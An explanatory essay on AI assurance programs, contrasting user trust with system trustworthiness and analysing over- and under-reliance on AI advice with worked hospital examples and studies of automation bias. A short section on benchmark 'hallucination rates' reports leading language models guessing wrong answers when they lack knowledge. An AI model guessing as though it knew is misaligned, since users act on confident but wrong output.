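# Raising user trust versus raising trustworthiness in AI assurance programs

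## What is the difference between trust in an AI system and its trustworthiness?

AI assurance is the practice of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, for example by testing, audit or certification. Governments and professional bodies promote it to keep faulty systems out of use and to make people feel confident enough to adopt the rest, and they usually state these two aims together. Designers who add explanations to an AI system's output and employers who train staff to work with one often share the second aim. The aims can conflict, because a certificate, an explanation or a training course may increase people's reliance on a system without improving the system, or their judgement of it, to the same degree.

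Distinguishing trust from trustworthiness requires separate words for what people believe about a system, what they do with its output, and what the system is actually like. Suppose a hospital's radiologists use an AI tool that marks each chest X-ray as suspicious or clear.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A person's attitude or belief that a system will do what they need, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire | Radiologists give the tool an average of 5 out of 7 in a staff survey |
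| Trustworthiness | The properties of a system, and of the people behind it, that make trust in it deserved for a given use | The tool works on this hospital's patients, and its developer reports faults promptly |
| Reliability | How often a system's output is correct, or safe to act on, in the task and setting of use | The tool is right on 900 of every 1,000 X-rays taken there |
| Reliance | What people do, that is, whether they act on the output | Radiologists sign off the tool's reading in 950 of every 1,000 cases |
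| AI assurance | Measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness | An outside auditor tests the tool and reports the results |

Users' trust in an AI tool and their reliance on it can change separately. If a hospital adds a certification mark to the login screen of its image-reading tool, the average trust rating in a survey of its radiologists may rise from 5 to 6. But if hospital rules still require a second doctor to approve every reading, the department may act on the same number of the tool's readings as before, so trust has risen but reliance has not. If two radiologists then leave and the rest have half as long for each image, they may sign off more of the tool's readings without trusting it more.

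Reliability can fall without anyone noticing. Suppose the hospital replaces its X-ray machines, the new images differ from those the developer used to train the tool, and the tool is now right on only 800 of every 1,000. The number of wrong readings has doubled, but survey scores and sign-offs don't change because nobody has rechecked the tool. Trustworthiness falls too, because reliability is part of it, but it can also fall alone. If the developer closes the team that investigates faults, the tool's accuracy won't immediately change, but the hospital will have lost one of its reasons for trusting the tool. Assurance can also change by itself. For example, an auditor may test the tool thoroughly but send the results to a purchasing office, where no radiologist sees them.

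When people's reliance on an AI system does not match its reliability, they may act on wrong output (over-reliance) or reject correct output (under-reliance). One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability, and an assurance program can improve calibration by lowering trust as well as by raising it.

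### O'Neill on trust and audit

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture given at Gresham College during the banking crisis, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2009) rejected the common idea that a good auditor is one who secures or increases trust. She argued that trust is valuable to the people who place it only if they place it well, although misplaced trust can be quite valuable "to those in the business of duping others". She concluded that forms of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having. In her view, audit is properly linked to trust only where it reveals who is trustworthy and who is not, and so gives people reasons to give or refuse their trust.

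Her second point concerned opinion polls. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures record attitudes toward a type of person or institution, which people can hold whatever the evidence. Evidence can, however, show that a judgement about a particular case is poor. Somebody may distrust bank managers in general and have good grounds for trusting their own. The number of people who trust something also doesn't show that it is trustworthy. O'Neill compared that inference to an advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, which she rejected. By the same argument, a survey in which most radiologists say they trust the X-ray tool measures the radiologists' attitudes, and the hospital would still have to find out how often the tool is right.

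In daily life, people judge others from repeated dealings with them, but they cannot do this with strangers, opaque institutions or specialist knowledge. Audits offer indirect evidence instead. O'Neill argued that this evidence puts pressure on those under audit to perform and helps outsiders decide whom to trust. A system of accountability can fail at either. Medical consent forms were her example of information too complex for its audience, since patients sign what they cannot follow and the signature mainly protects the doctor from liability. School league tables simplify too much. Parents can understand them easily, but only because the compilers treat exam marks in all subjects as equivalent, which goes well beyond the evidence. Anyone who designs a certificate for an AI system faces the same choice between a full technical report that few users will read and a simple mark that leaves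 out most of what the auditor learned.

In the lecture, O'Neill observed that public trust had declined during two or three decades of stricter accountability. She suspected that this intended remedy was at fault, but noted that there had been little systematic investigation. The coincidence of the two trends does not show that one caused the other, but her argument about well-placed trust does not depend on that causal link.

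One might also doubt that O'Neill's argument about people and institutions applies to software, since she wanted evidence of honesty and motivation, among other things, and a diagnostic tool has neither in any ordinary sense. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) reviews a debate in which some philosophers conclude that AI can be reliable but cannot be a genuine object of trust. This is less of a problem for assurance than it seems, because the developer who reports or conceals a fault is a person or a company with motives. The definition of trustworthiness above includes the people behind the system for that reason.

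### The case that assurance programs make for themselves

The UK government set out its program in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). "Third-party" refers to assurance by firms independent of both the developer and the organisation that uses the system. The roadmap argues that assurance provides ways to measure and communicate trustworthiness, and so "can increase confidence in AI systems, supporting AI adoption and economic growth". Ministers put the point more firmly to Parliament the same day in a written statement, DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), which said that a world-leading assurance market "will build confidence in and drive adoption of AI".

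The European Commission had reasoned similarly in its 2020 White Paper on AI. Laux and colleagues quote the paper as calling lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" and planning an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to take up AI applications. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, likewise aimed both to promote uptake and to address risk. The text that the European Parliament approved in 2024 kept this aim. According to Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, the legislators presented protection of health, safety and fundamental rights as a condition for the EU to lead in the uptake of trustworthy AI. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In its Digital Omnibus proposal of November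 2025, the Commission proposed postponing those duties, to December 2027 at the latest for most such systems and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

This strategy has some merit. Laux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can create trust on command, and that signalling trustworthiness is the most promising option for a regulator who wants people to try a new technology. If the hospital's tool is good but its radiologists ignore it, patients lose out, and credible evidence of the tool's quality could help.

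The weak point is the first step, from assurance to confidence. An audit that finds serious faults should reduce confidence in the system, and sometimes its adoption. A supporter of the roadmap could answer that developers will then fix the faults, or that removing bad products raises confidence in the rest of the market. Both answers are plausible, but they make the benefit depend on whether audits separate good systems from bad ones, and a general rise in confidence would not show that they had.

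DSIT's figures for success do not measure this. It valued the UK assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, measured as gross value added (the value of what firms produce, minus the cost of the goods and services they use up). It counted over 524 companies in the market, but elsewhere in the same document estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms. It also reported some 12,500 jobs and growth signals at 80% of specialised UK firms, and judged the market larger, relative to economic activity, than those of the United States, Germany and France. The headline forecast was a market of over £18.8 billion by 2035. Other projections are much lower, such as the £6.53 billion for the same year in BCS's *What is AI assurance*.

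All of these figures describe the size of the assurance market. The larger forecast also assumes that barriers to widespread AI adoption will have been removed by then. Adoption is therefore an input to the forecast, whereas the government expects it to result from assurance. The market could grow simply because more organisations had bought AI and needed it checked, or because customers and insurers had begun to ask for paperwork. Growth would be weak evidence that assurance had raised confidence, and no evidence that the confidence was justified.

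### The UK program since 2025

DSIT admitted that the quality of assurance was unclear and considered three ways to improve it: certifying the individuals who do the work, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals and left certification of AI products out of the plan. The department is working mainly through the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which it launched in June 2026 and which is led by BCS, the chartered professional body for IT. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists members including the national accreditation service, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. The consortium will initially run for one year.

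BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the consortium's planned outputs: a skills and competencies framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a statement of the information assurance providers need from their clients, and recommendations on data standards and the future of the profession. These are sensible goals for a new profession, but they all concern the people who carry out assurance. The consortium could deliver all of them without anyone learning whether users of an assured system catch more of its mistakes.

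Within weeks of the launch, Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, and in July 2026 the new government abolished DSIT. AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. The fact sheet does not list the assurance program. Penketh, BCS's head of policy development, wrote in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that the organisation was awaiting official confirmation of where the consortium would sit.

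The work has nonetheless continued. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who announced the consortium, kept the AI brief and joined the cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, runs the consortium's industry advisory group. Its *One year on* (2026), published ahead of a review event in late September, described the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information needs as underway, and noted the launch of a Centre for AI Measurement. The centre, led by NPL, is meant to make AI testing more scientifically rigorous, and of everything in the program it comes closest to addressing whether AI systems work.

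There are also signs of a change in emphasis. At the launch in June, BCS quoted Narayan as saying that if Britons are to seize the benefits of AI, "they need to be able to trust it". In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority" and stressed the need for institutions with the expertise to act. This is closer to a concern with trustworthiness than with trust, although one speech does not amount to a change in the program. techUK contrasts "justified trust" with "assumed confidence", so people inside the consortium are familiar with the distinction, but the program still has no published way of telling one from the other.

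### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues object that the European Commission conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They examined the 2021 proposal, not the final law, and limited their analysis to the public sector. The proposal prohibited AI practices with "unacceptable" risks. High-risk systems had to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before going on the market, and any remaining risks had to be "acceptable". A system that met these conditions counted as trustworthy.

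Laux and colleagues see at least two problems with this. First, deciding what is acceptable is partly a value judgement, on which citizens and technical experts may disagree. The proposal left most such decisions to developers, who could choose internal controls over an outside auditor for a significant number of high-risk systems. Second, Laux and colleagues argue that developers and institutions have to establish and maintain trustworthiness through repeated checks, communication and accountability, so they consider it futile to label a complex system trustworthy before it reaches the market. For example, the hospital's tool has not changed since it passed the assessment, but it is wrong twice as often with the new X-ray machines.

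The natural reply is that people depend on expert checks all the time. Patients don't test the hospital's equipment, and few radiologists could evaluate a machine-learning model even if they had the time. Ho and Caals make a version of this argument about digital health. They describe the Act as a "division of epistemic labour" (the work of finding things out) among users, providers, deployers and public authorities. Its legal requirements serve as proxies for trustworthiness, and nobody deciding whether to trust a system could investigate every system from scratch.

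This seems right but incomplete, and O'Neill would presumably agree, since her case for audit also rests on the need for indirect evidence. It is a reason to reject the view that users should judge AI systems unaided. It does not settle who should decide which risks are acceptable, and it helps only where the proxies track what they stand for. Ho and Caals themselves expect the standard proxies to be inadequate for systems still being tested in real-world conditions, and argue for different ones there. The objection about time applies less to the Act than it suggests, because the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. How much protection that gives depends on whether the monitoring would detect a local change like the hospital's, and on whether the radiologists would be told.

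### Cues, and whose trust is at stake

Users never observe trustworthiness directly. The psychologist Nadine Schlicker and colleagues based their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, published in 2025, on this fact. They distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, and describe how people form their perception from cues such as an accuracy figure, an explanation, a certificate, a polished screen or a colleague's remark. A person can assess a system accurately only if the cues are relevant to its actual trustworthiness and available to the person, who must then detect them and use them correctly.

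Each step can go wrong in the hospital. A certificate based on images from other hospitals is only partly relevant. A breakdown of accuracy by type of X-ray machine would be highly relevant, but it is not available if the developer keeps it in an internal file, and most radiologists will not detect it if it is on page 60 of the manual. They will detect the certification mark on the login screen, but may use it badly by assuming that somebody has tested the tool on patients like theirs. The model is a theoretical framework, so it does not establish how often any of this happens. It explains how a change to the login screen could raise trust with no change to the tool. It also suggests asking of any measure meant to build trust which cue it adds or improves, and how closely that cue follows the system's real performance.

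One person's assessment can also become the next person's cue. A regulator's approval reassures the buyer, and the buyer's decision reassures the staff, who may suppose that the hospital would not have bought a bad tool. It therefore matters whose trust a program seeks. Much of the demand that promoters of assurance describe comes from organisations, although they often speak of the public. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) mentions investors who require assurance evidence before they commit money, insurers who consider it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams that write AI governance into contracts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that certification would serve as "a mark of quality" that helps assurance firms win private contracts. Such a mark would build customers' trust in the assurance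 firm, which is two steps removed from the trust of a clinician using an AI tool to read an X-ray.

These parties face different decisions. A regulator decides whether the tool may go on sale, and the hospital's managers decide whether to buy it. Average accuracy is a reasonable basis for both decisions, provided the managers also know how the tool performs on their own patients and machines. A radiologist decides whether to accept the tool's reading of a particular image. O'Neill warned that evidence useful for holding institutions to account may not be the evidence people need for placing and refusing trust, and this clearly applies to the radiologist. At 90% accuracy, 100 of every 1,000 readings are wrong, and the certificate is the same for all 1,000. Unless it comes with details of where the tool tends to fail, the certificate can make radiologists more willing to accept the tool's readings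 in general, but it cannot help them identify the 100 they should reject.

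## When does more reliance do good, and when does it do harm?

A hospital that persuades its radiologists to accept more of an AI tool's readings will gain correct diagnoses where the tool is right and the radiologist would have been wrong, and lose them where the reverse is true. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how often the tool is right, how accurate the radiologists are without it, and which additional readings they accept.

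### The accuracy of a person using AI

Suppose a radiologist either accepts the tool's reading or uses their own judgement instead. Five numbers then determine how often the final diagnosis is correct. The values below are for a more sceptical department than the one in the earlier example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Share of readings the tool gets right | 0.90 |
| a1 | Share of right readings that radiologists accept | 0.60 |
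| a0 | Share of wrong readings that radiologists accept | 0.40 |
| h1 | How often radiologists' own answers are right, on cases the tool gets right | 0.75 |
| h0 | How often radiologists' own answers are right, on cases the tool gets wrong | 0.50 |

I set h0 below h1 because X-rays that are hard for the tool are often hard for people too.

When the tool is right, the diagnosis is correct if the radiologist accepts the reading, or sets it aside and reaches the right answer anyway. When the tool is wrong, the diagnosis is correct only if the radiologist sets the reading aside and has the right answer. Weighting the two situations by how often they occur gives:

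Accuracy = r[a1 + (1 − a1)h1] + (1 − r)(1 − a0)h0

In the example, the radiologists correctly diagnose 810 of the 900 cases the tool gets right and 30 of the 100 it gets wrong, so their accuracy is 84%. Without the tool, it would be 72.5%.

Now suppose the hospital displays a certificate that raises a1 by d1 and a0 by d0, and changes nothing else. Accepting more right readings helps only where the radiologist would have been wrong, and accepting more wrong readings hurts only where the radiologist would have been right. Accuracy therefore rises only if:

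r·d1·(1 − h1) > (1 − r)·d0·h0

The two sides match two outcomes in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which classifies decisions by comparing a user's initial answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer. The left side is "correct AI reliance", where a user starts out wrong and switches to right advice, and the right side is "over-reliance", where a user starts out right and switches to wrong advice. Over-reliance in this sense is narrower than acting on any wrong output, because a user who would have been wrong anyway loses no correct answer by accepting the advice. When the user and the AI agree from the start, the final answer doesn't show whether the user relied on the AI.

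### The break-even point

If the certificate raises acceptance of right and wrong readings equally, d1 and d0 cancel out and the condition becomes r > h0 / (h0 + 1 − h1). This means that an equal rise in acceptance improves accuracy exactly when the AI is right more often than its user would be alone on the same cases. With h1 at 0.75 and h0 at 0.5, the tool must be right more than 67% of the time, and at that threshold the radiologists working alone would also be right 67% of the time.

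However, some errors do more harm than others. If each correct diagnosis lost by accepting an additional wrong reading counts three times as much as each one gained, the right side of the condition triples and the break-even accuracy rises to 86%. The weighting can also favor acceptance. If the additional right readings mostly reveal cancers that radiologists would have missed, while the additional errors mostly lead to unnecessary scans, a lost diagnosis might count only a third as much as a gained one, and the break-even accuracy would fall to 40%.

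"Reliance rising faster than reliability" means that acceptance has gone up and, at the system's actual reliability, the extra acceptance does more harm than good, with each harm and benefit weighted by its importance. Improving the AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to avoid this outcome.

The formula holds h1 and h0 fixed, but radiologists who expect to accept the tool's reading may look at the image less carefully. Both values must also be for the cases where radiologists change their behavior. If a certificate persuades them to give up answers they had good reason to be sure of, h0 on those cases could be well above the department's average.

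### Why average accuracy can rise while more errors go uncaught

Suppose the certificate raises both acceptance rates in the example by 20 percentage points.

| Per 1,000 X-rays | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right readings accepted, of 900 | 540 | 720 |
| Wrong readings accepted, of 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 840 | 875 |

The department gains 45 correct diagnoses and loses 10, so its accuracy rises from 84% to 87.5%. But the catch rate, the share of wrong readings that radiologists reject, falls from 60% to 40%. Accuracy rises anyway because right readings outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. A manager who tracks only average accuracy would see an improvement and miss the extra errors.

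This can happen even if the tool improves. If its accuracy rose from 90% to 92% but radiologists accepted 60% of its wrong readings instead of 40%, they would accept 48 wrong readings per 1,000 instead of 40.

The same rise in acceptance can also be reasonable on one set of machines and excessive on another. If new X-ray machines cut the tool's accuracy to 80%, the certificate gains 40 correct diagnoses and loses 20, which still raises average accuracy. But if each loss counts three times as much as a gain, the losses outweigh the gains by 60 to 40, and the certificate does more harm than good. At 90% accuracy, the gains outweighed the losses by 45 to 30 under the same weighting.

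The hospital also can't judge any of this from the overall acceptance rate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and users who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their joint accuracy is 100% if the users override only wrong outputs, but 33.3% if they override only right ones.

Whether more reliance does good or harm depends on discrimination, the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and to act on it. This ability is central to the definition of appropriate reliance that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes from earlier work. In the hospital, radiologists who accepted every reading would reach the tool's 90%. They would reach 95% if they accepted every correct reading and rejected every wrong one, and they can exceed 90% only by discriminating. *A Decision Theoretic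 Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly proposes comparing experimental results with the best possible combination of human and AI predictions, and with the human or the AI alone.

In legal review, relying on AI has both helped and hurt accuracy. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to check whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a party who has not responded to a lawsuit. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unassisted reviewers had avoided. They gained more accuracy by accepting its correct recommendations than they lost by accepting these mistakes, and they generally did better than either the assistant alone or unassisted people.

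*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports a similar pattern for trust. Participants who felt more related to the AI, on a scale that included questions about trust, were more accurate (a correlation of 0.26) and over-relied more (0.22). Both correlations are modest and neither establishes a cause, but we would expect them if trust made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice.

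### The case for raising trust

The formula supports a strong argument for raising reliance on a good system. With the 90% tool, a certificate would improve accuracy even if it raised acceptance of wrong readings four times as much as acceptance of right ones. A hospital that waited for radiologists to become better judges of the tool would miss those correct diagnoses in the meantime. As AI improves, more people will be less accurate than the systems they use.

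There is also good evidence that people ignore advice that would help them. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people reject an algorithm that outperforms the human alternative. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews several cases among experts. Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters used algorithmic advice less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. Jussupow and colleagues found that experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

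The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from the records of 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI model's estimate of the probability of each condition. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

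The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it used only the X-ray. Most of them would have come closer to the specialists' view by following it. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their average accuracy did not improve. In the statistical model that best fitted their behavior, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues liken this neglect to the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues described in 2015.

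This is under-reliance on a large scale, but it supports a campaign to raise trust less than it seems to. In a final survey, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in clinical practice. Their attitudes were already fairly favorable, so a higher trust score might have changed little.

The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence. Both had drawn on the same X-ray, so the radiologists counted some of the same information twice. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that this double counting can make the AI's help harmful, whereas giving the AI too little weight would not do so by itself. AI assistance improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Persuading radiologists to give every prediction more weight would probably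 increase both the benefit in the confident cases and the harm in the uncertain ones. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it.

The break-even point also varies between users. A radiologist who is right on 95% of the cases the tool gets right, and on 70% of those it gets wrong, has a break-even point of 93%. An equal rise in acceptance of a tool that is 90% accurate would make this radiologist less accurate, though it would help most of their colleagues.

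### Under-reliance on language models

Recent studies suggest that experts also under-rely on language models, though much of the evidence concerns older models. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 experienced trivia players with 16 AI agents in 24 competitive matches. On some questions, each human team recorded an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then chose a final answer. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of cases. Overall, humans and AI did better together than either did alone.

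Under-reliance rose sharply, to 64.5%, when one of the two AI teammates repeated the humans' initial wrong answer. When the humans and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence scores to choose between their answers did barely better than chance. The teams also reached a correct answer in 5.5% of cases where neither the humans nor the AI had started with one, a benefit the formula leaves out.

The same players relied on AI too much, rather than too little, when they had to decide in advance whether it could answer without their approval. They could mute an AI teammate, but 73% of their muting decisions came later than ideal, often after the teammate had lost them points. When they muted too early, though, they did so by a wide margin. Under-reliance is therefore not a fixed trait of these users, and urging them to trust AI more in general would have helped with some of their decisions and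 hurt with others.

The agents in these matches used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Their accuracy on the questions ranged from 30% to 80%. If people judge today's models by their experience of these older ones, they probably reject more good advice now than they did in the matches. But people's habits may also have changed, and we can't tell from the study whether the habits or the models have changed faster.

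Wolczynski and colleagues isolated under-reliance more cleanly by giving participants only appropriate advice. In their online experiment, people made a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of the advice as the decisions went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with one's own judgement. Because the AI never gave wrong advice, the experiment could not show whether a remedy for under-reliance would also make people accept errors.

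### Reliability depends on the task and on when a model declines

All these calculations need a value for r, but a general-purpose model does not have a single one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on an overall index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, but 3 points lower on the firm's index of coding agents (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Most of that drop came from a test of answering questions about software, where the new model was more likely to omit key facts. A company that relied more on the model for this work because its overall score had improved would have made a mistake.

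Reliability also depends on whether a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields including law, health and software engineering, and reports a "hallucination rate" that in effect measures guessing. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that declined every question it could not answer correctly would score 0%, however few it got right.

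The leading models differ widely on this measure. In late October, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered more questions correctly. Evidently, a model can know more than most others and still guess often.

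The published scores also allow a rough calculation of how reliable a model's answers are when it gives one, leaving partial answers aside.

| Model | Right answers per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 20 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 50 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 170 | 79% |

Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers and by far the most wrong ones. For a user with the same abilities as the radiologists in the example, all three models are above the 67% break-even point, but only the two Gemini models are above 86%. The more harm a wrong answer does, the stronger the case for relying on a model that gives fewer right answers but declines to answer more often.

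These figures are not error rates for everyday use. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the models answer 3,000 open-ended questions without tools, so a model that can search the web may do considerably better. The firm also removed questions that had become too easy.

A tool that declines some cases can improve results without any change in users' trust. Suppose that, after the certificate goes up, the hospital's tool starts declining half of the 100 X-rays it would have misread. The radiologists diagnose those 50 themselves and get 25 right, up from 10. Overall accuracy rises from 87.5% to 89%, and the number of wrong readings they accept falls from 60 to 30. The benefit depends on which cases the tool declines, because declining an X-ray it would have read correctly lowers the chance of a correct diagnosis from 95% to 75%.

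Declining to advise may also affect how users treat the advice they do receive. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, some participants had an AI that advised on every decision, and others had one that advised on only some and told them it was selective. Participants who saw themselves as experts accepted more advice from the selective AI, while those who did not tended to accept less. Better advice cannot explain the difference, because the researchers chose at random when the AI would decline and kept the quality of its advice the same. People who see themselves as experts may therefore rely more on a system that sometimes declines, even if it declines on the wrong decisions.

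## How often do people follow automated advice that is wrong?

In the hospital example, radiologists accepted 40% of the tool's wrong readings before the certificate went up and 60% afterwards. Studies of real users have found rates from about a quarter to about four-fifths, depending on the task, the people and what the researchers counted.

### Errors of omission and commission

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots on simulated flights where they could rely too much on the cockpit's automated systems. They distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated system gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction or warning from the system, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. A radiologist makes an omission error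 by overlooking a tumour that detection software did not mark, and a commission error by ordering a scan for a healthy patient because the software marked a harmless shadow.

People also miss problems when they have no automation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared students who had an automated aid with students who did not. Each of the 80 students flew eight simulated flights, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

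Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Overall, though, students with the aid did better, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. This matches the earlier calculation, in which average accuracy rises while more of the system's errors go uncaught.

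The students over-relied heavily on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was actually 94%. A survey would have suggested that they trusted the aid too little. Their beliefs still had some influence, since students who believed the aid made more errors tended to follow fewer of its wrong instructions (a correlation of -0.44).

### Experiments with clinicians

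*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. It suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the share rated correctly fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

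Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many the radiologists would have misread without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the researchers made up the suggestions, so the results describe how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product.

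A more recent study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested a commercial AI tool with ten readers from the NHS breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone, then read them again with the AI six weeks later. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers alone but only 39% with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less closely with the AI.

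The same readers resisted commission errors. On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, they cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. The AI attached a suspicion score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. All ten read the cases alone first and then with the AI, so a general reluctance to recall women in the second round could explain part of both changes. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a separate study from Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in around a third of cases.

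*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs using software that warned of possible mistakes. Compared with no warnings, correct warnings reduced missed prescribing errors by 38% to 47%, depending on the type of scenario, while faulty software increased them by 25% to 33%. The students also accepted false warnings in 52% to 66% of cases.

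### When outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians who follow wrong advice learn from the results, in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with a rare disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

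The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group of patients. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates.

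| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' decisions made the AI's mistake harder to see. When the drug was effective, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without it.

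Their ratings for this group are also close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in each experiment. Many physicians may therefore have judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered, without comparing them with untreated patients. People often make this mistake when judging causes, with or without AI. It would explain why the physicians thought a useless drug worked, but not why they rated it differently for the two groups, since treated patients recovered equally often in both.

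The AI label may not have been necessary either. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern in internet users without attributing the classification to an AI. They acknowledge that physicians who knew nothing about an invented disease had some reason to defer to the only guidance available, but argue that the recoveries should at least have changed the final ratings.

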